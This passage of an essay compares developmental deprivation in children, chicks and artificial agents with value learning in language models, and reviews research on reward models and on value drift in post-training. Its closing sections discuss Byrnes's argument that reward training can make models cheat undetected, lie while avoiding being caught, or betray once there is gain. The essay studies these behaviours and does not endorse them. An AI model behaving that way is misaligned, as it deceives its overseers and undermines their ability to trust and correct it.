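Many of the Romanian adoptees were still over-friendly in their early twenties. This is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the unmet-want explanation, because children who were merely looking for somebody to attach to should have stopped once they had devoted parents. The explanation has to include something more, such as a sensitive period for attachment or a habit that later experience couldn't undo.

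### Chicks and networks with the same view

Neglected children and filtered language models differ both in what they experience and in how they learn, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Experiments with newborn chicks came much closer to giving two kinds of learner the same experience.

Each chick hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object it saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object, often from an angle the chick had never seen, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A chick got a trial right if it spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks got 79% of trials right when they saw that object from familiar angles and 69% when they saw it from new ones, compared with 50% expected by chance.

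Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a virtual copy of the chamber and trained networks on unlabelled pictures from a simulated camera moving around inside it. The best training methods produced networks that recognised the objects about as well as the chicks did.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended this to five training methods, which scored 68.5% to 82.6% on new views. The networks used 10,000 pictures from each version of the chamber. If a chick's brain takes in a new picture every tenth of a second, as Lee and colleagues assume for a rough comparison, the chick gets 36,000 in its first hour. So the networks' success didn't depend on seeing far more pictures than a chick does.

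Part of the networks' ability came from their design. Pandey and colleagues found that before any training, the features of a 10-layer network supported a score of 60.1%, and those of a 34-layer network supported 76.1%. The best training method raised the 10-layer network's score to 88.9%. These networks process neighbouring parts of a picture together, which suits pictures of solid objects. A model can therefore start with useful built-in structure even if it has nothing like a drive.

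The researchers tested the networks and the chicks somewhat differently, however. To score a network, they trained a simple classifier on its features, using labelled pictures of both objects. This measures whether the network has learned enough to tell the objects apart. The chicks got no labels and had to go to one object rather than the other without prompting.

### When the machines had to choose

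In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave the machines a task closer to the chicks'. They trained 312 agents, each a network in a simulated body that could move around the virtual chamber. Like the chicks, the agents got no reward from the experimenters for approaching the object. They did have a built-in reward for novelty, which the researchers calculated in three ways.

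| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time near the familiar object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that developed a preference for it over a blank screen | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised it from new angles | 87% | 5% |

About a fifth of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object in the recognition test, probably because it often looked more like the picture they had grown up with than the familiar object did from a new angle. Agents with one version of the novelty reward spent 67% of their time near the familiar object, while agents with another version spent 50%, which is chance.

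The chicks were severely deprived of social contact, with no mother or companions. They still formed a strong preference for the one moving thing available, as we would expect if an inborn drive had been directed at an abnormal object. The agents had the same surroundings but a different source of reward, and most of them never formed the preference.

Drives may not explain the whole gap. The agents' visual networks had only two layers, far fewer than the networks that had learned to recognise the objects well, so a better visual system might have closed part of the gap in recognition. But a weak visual system is a less plausible explanation for an agent's failure to prefer a moving object to a blank screen.

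Chicks may bring expectations to experience as well as drives. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024, *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*) raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind another. After thousands of these events, the chicks still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. The two worlds were equally predictable, so a system trained only to predict should have been able to learn either rule.

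Wood and colleagues didn't test any networks, and their sample of eight chicks is small. They note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump around develop impaired object permanence, so some kinds of experience can override the expectation or stop it developing. The team also suggests that waves of activity that pass through the retina before hatching prepare the brain to expect continuous movement, so the expectation may not be specified directly by the genes.

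### Artificial fish that learned to shoal

Social behaviour can develop without a social drive. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) put neural networks into simulated fish and raised them together in virtual tanks. The only built-in reward was for curiosity. The artificial fish learned to stay close together, much as young zebrafish do, under all four ways the team calculated that reward.

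The artificial fish also came to prefer their own group, later staying near fish of the colour they had been raised with, whether orange or blue. Most spent almost all their time with the familiar colour, whereas real zebrafish in a similar experiment spent about 62% of theirs.

McGraw and colleagues think this happened because other fish are the least predictable things in a young fish's surroundings, so a learner that seeks surprises will follow them. If so, evolution needn't have supplied a separate drive for company, and Byrnes may be wrong to expect a dedicated circuit behind every basic social tendency.

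The team then raised some artificial fish alone in the same tank, in effect a selective deprivation study of a machine. These fish later showed little or no preference for either group. Unlike some neglected children, they didn't start seeking company from strangers. Their training had not rewarded company as such, so growing up alone left them without a group preference rather than with an unmet want for company.

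The experiment is a good reason not to infer a social drive from social behaviour alone. But the fish did have a drive, curiosity, and reducing it to a thousandth of its strength generally prevented them from developing social preferences. Swimming near others is also very different from caring about them. A curious machine might follow the owner of a lost wallet because the owner is interesting to watch, yet have no inclination to return the wallet.

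### What text can pass on from people with drives

A language model's prediction objective is somewhat like a drive, in that it determines what pretraining reinforces. But it acts only during training. When somebody uses the finished model, prediction error no longer changes its parameters, whereas hunger affects a child in the moment.

Rewards in post-training are a closer match to innate drives, since they reinforce some of the model's own outputs over others. But developers choose what to reward, and they may choose correct code or polite answers rather than the company of others.

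Text can also teach a model patterns of behaviour that human social drives produced, without giving it those drives. Suppose a man runs after a bus to return a wallet because he can imagine how worried the owner is, and later writes about it. A model trained on his story learns to continue similar stories with the same kinds of actions and reasons.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that pretraining is very unlike human imitation. Training on text where the next letter is "a" directly makes the model more likely to output "a", whereas hearing a word doesn't make a person say it. People imitate others because they want to, and they are choosy about whom they imitate. A person might take up skateboarding because somebody they admire does it, or avoid it because somebody they despise does.

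Byrnes also describes seeing a man called Ahmed wait in a queue and get an ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join unless they already want one. Most people also have some inborn wish to fit in, so what others do affects what they want. Pretraining teaches a model to copy the behaviour without relying on a desire for ice cream or a wish to fit in. Byrnes accepts that the model also picks up human-like desires and habits, because they are part of what produces the behaviour in the text.

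A lack of inborn drives therefore doesn't show that a model has no values. If its choices consistently depended on the owner's loss, that would be evidence that it has values, wherever they came from. Their origin may still affect how long they last.

### Rewards that inherit their values from text

Developers often produce rewards with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers during post-training. This scoring role is similar to that of Byrnes's steering system. But developers usually build the reward model from a language model too, so what it learned in pretraining may influence what it rewards.

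Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and the rest on Google's Gemma models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores of agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern a person's own goals, with the scores of communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

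The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing ever. In one pair trained by the same developer on the same human choices, the Gemma-based model ranked "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" highest.

The difference was only moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers for both groups of models included more words about relationships (communion) than about personal goals (agency). The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

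Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave to these words. They then trained their own reward models from the two families, using identical human choices and settings. The gap between the families was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In further runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers.

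That much data wasn't always enough. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

The study measured preferences about single words, not conduct. It also can't isolate the effect of the training text, because Llama and Gemma differ in their design and other training too. It shows that the starting model matters, but not which documents made the difference. The team's own reward models also started from versions that had already had some post-training.

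The starting model affects post-training in a second way. In the standard method, developers reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving too far from where it began. Christian and colleagues give the ideal result as

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is its reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly rewards count, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewards therefore multiply the probabilities that a model already has.

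Suppose one model says it would return a wallet 60% of the time and another says so 20% of the time. If the same reward makes returning it four times as likely relative to keeping it, the first model rises to 86% and the second to 50%, so they remain far apart.

If developers removed moral text from pretraining and built both the assistant and its reward model from the resulting base model, the reward model might have the same gap as the assistant it was supposed to correct. No experiment has tested this. An infant's steering system is much less exposed to this problem because, by Byrnes's account, the child doesn't learn its basic rewards from the people around it.

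### Whether imitated values survive more reward training

Even a model that has picked up good behaviour from text may not keep it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds. Some is nice and will stay nice, some is nice only until there is something to gain by betrayal, and the rest is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human approval removes much of the grumpy behaviour, but the people giving approval can't tell the two nice kinds apart. Training on whether a task succeeds then favours whatever works, including cheating that goes unnoticed. Byrnes supports this partly with users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more, but the proportions he gives for the three kinds are illustrative, not measured.

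He took the argument further in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He argues that a system can become highly capable by imitating skilled people or by searching for whatever actions achieve an objective. Imitation brings some human decency with it, but a powerful search doesn't, and tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". This is very close to the rule about stealing that Alexander thought a young child couldn't learn because they would judge risk too poorly.

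Byrnes thinks imitation still accounts for nearly all of what language models can do. In an invented example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof starts at $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises it to 0.1%, a factor of $10^{47}$, and later training raises it to 30%, a factor of 300. Later training could have a large effect on motives even if it accounts for little of the improvement, and Byrnes expects the danger to grow as developers do more reward training.

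In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one commenter saw a more than 50% chance that developers could prevent such an ASI by training a model's character first and maintaining it during later training. Byrnes answered that character training depends on pretraining. It works because people who write "I will be honest" usually go on to say something honest. If everyone on the internet who wrote those words then told a lie, the same training would produce a liar. So the further a model moves from what it learned in pretraining, the less reason we have to expect character training to work.

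Another commenter replied that people pursue difficult goals for years without becoming ruthless, because they notice when a goal starts to conflict with what they care about. This is a fair objection to the idea that pursuing goals always weakens values. But people have drives that supply rewards throughout their lives. A woman who becomes hard-nosed at work may still feel terrible when a friend cries, and that feeling can change what she does next. A model that learned kindness from text has no separate source of reward to restore that kindness unless developers provide one.

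The experiments so far support neither side fully. Tice and colleagues found that good behaviour learned in pretraining survived ordinary further training but weakened after training on harmful advice. Neither kind of further training rewarded a model for succeeding by any available means, the case that worries Byrnes. To test that case, researchers could take models pretrained with and without good examples, train both on tasks where undetected cheating earns reward, and measure how quickly each starts to cheat on other tasks.
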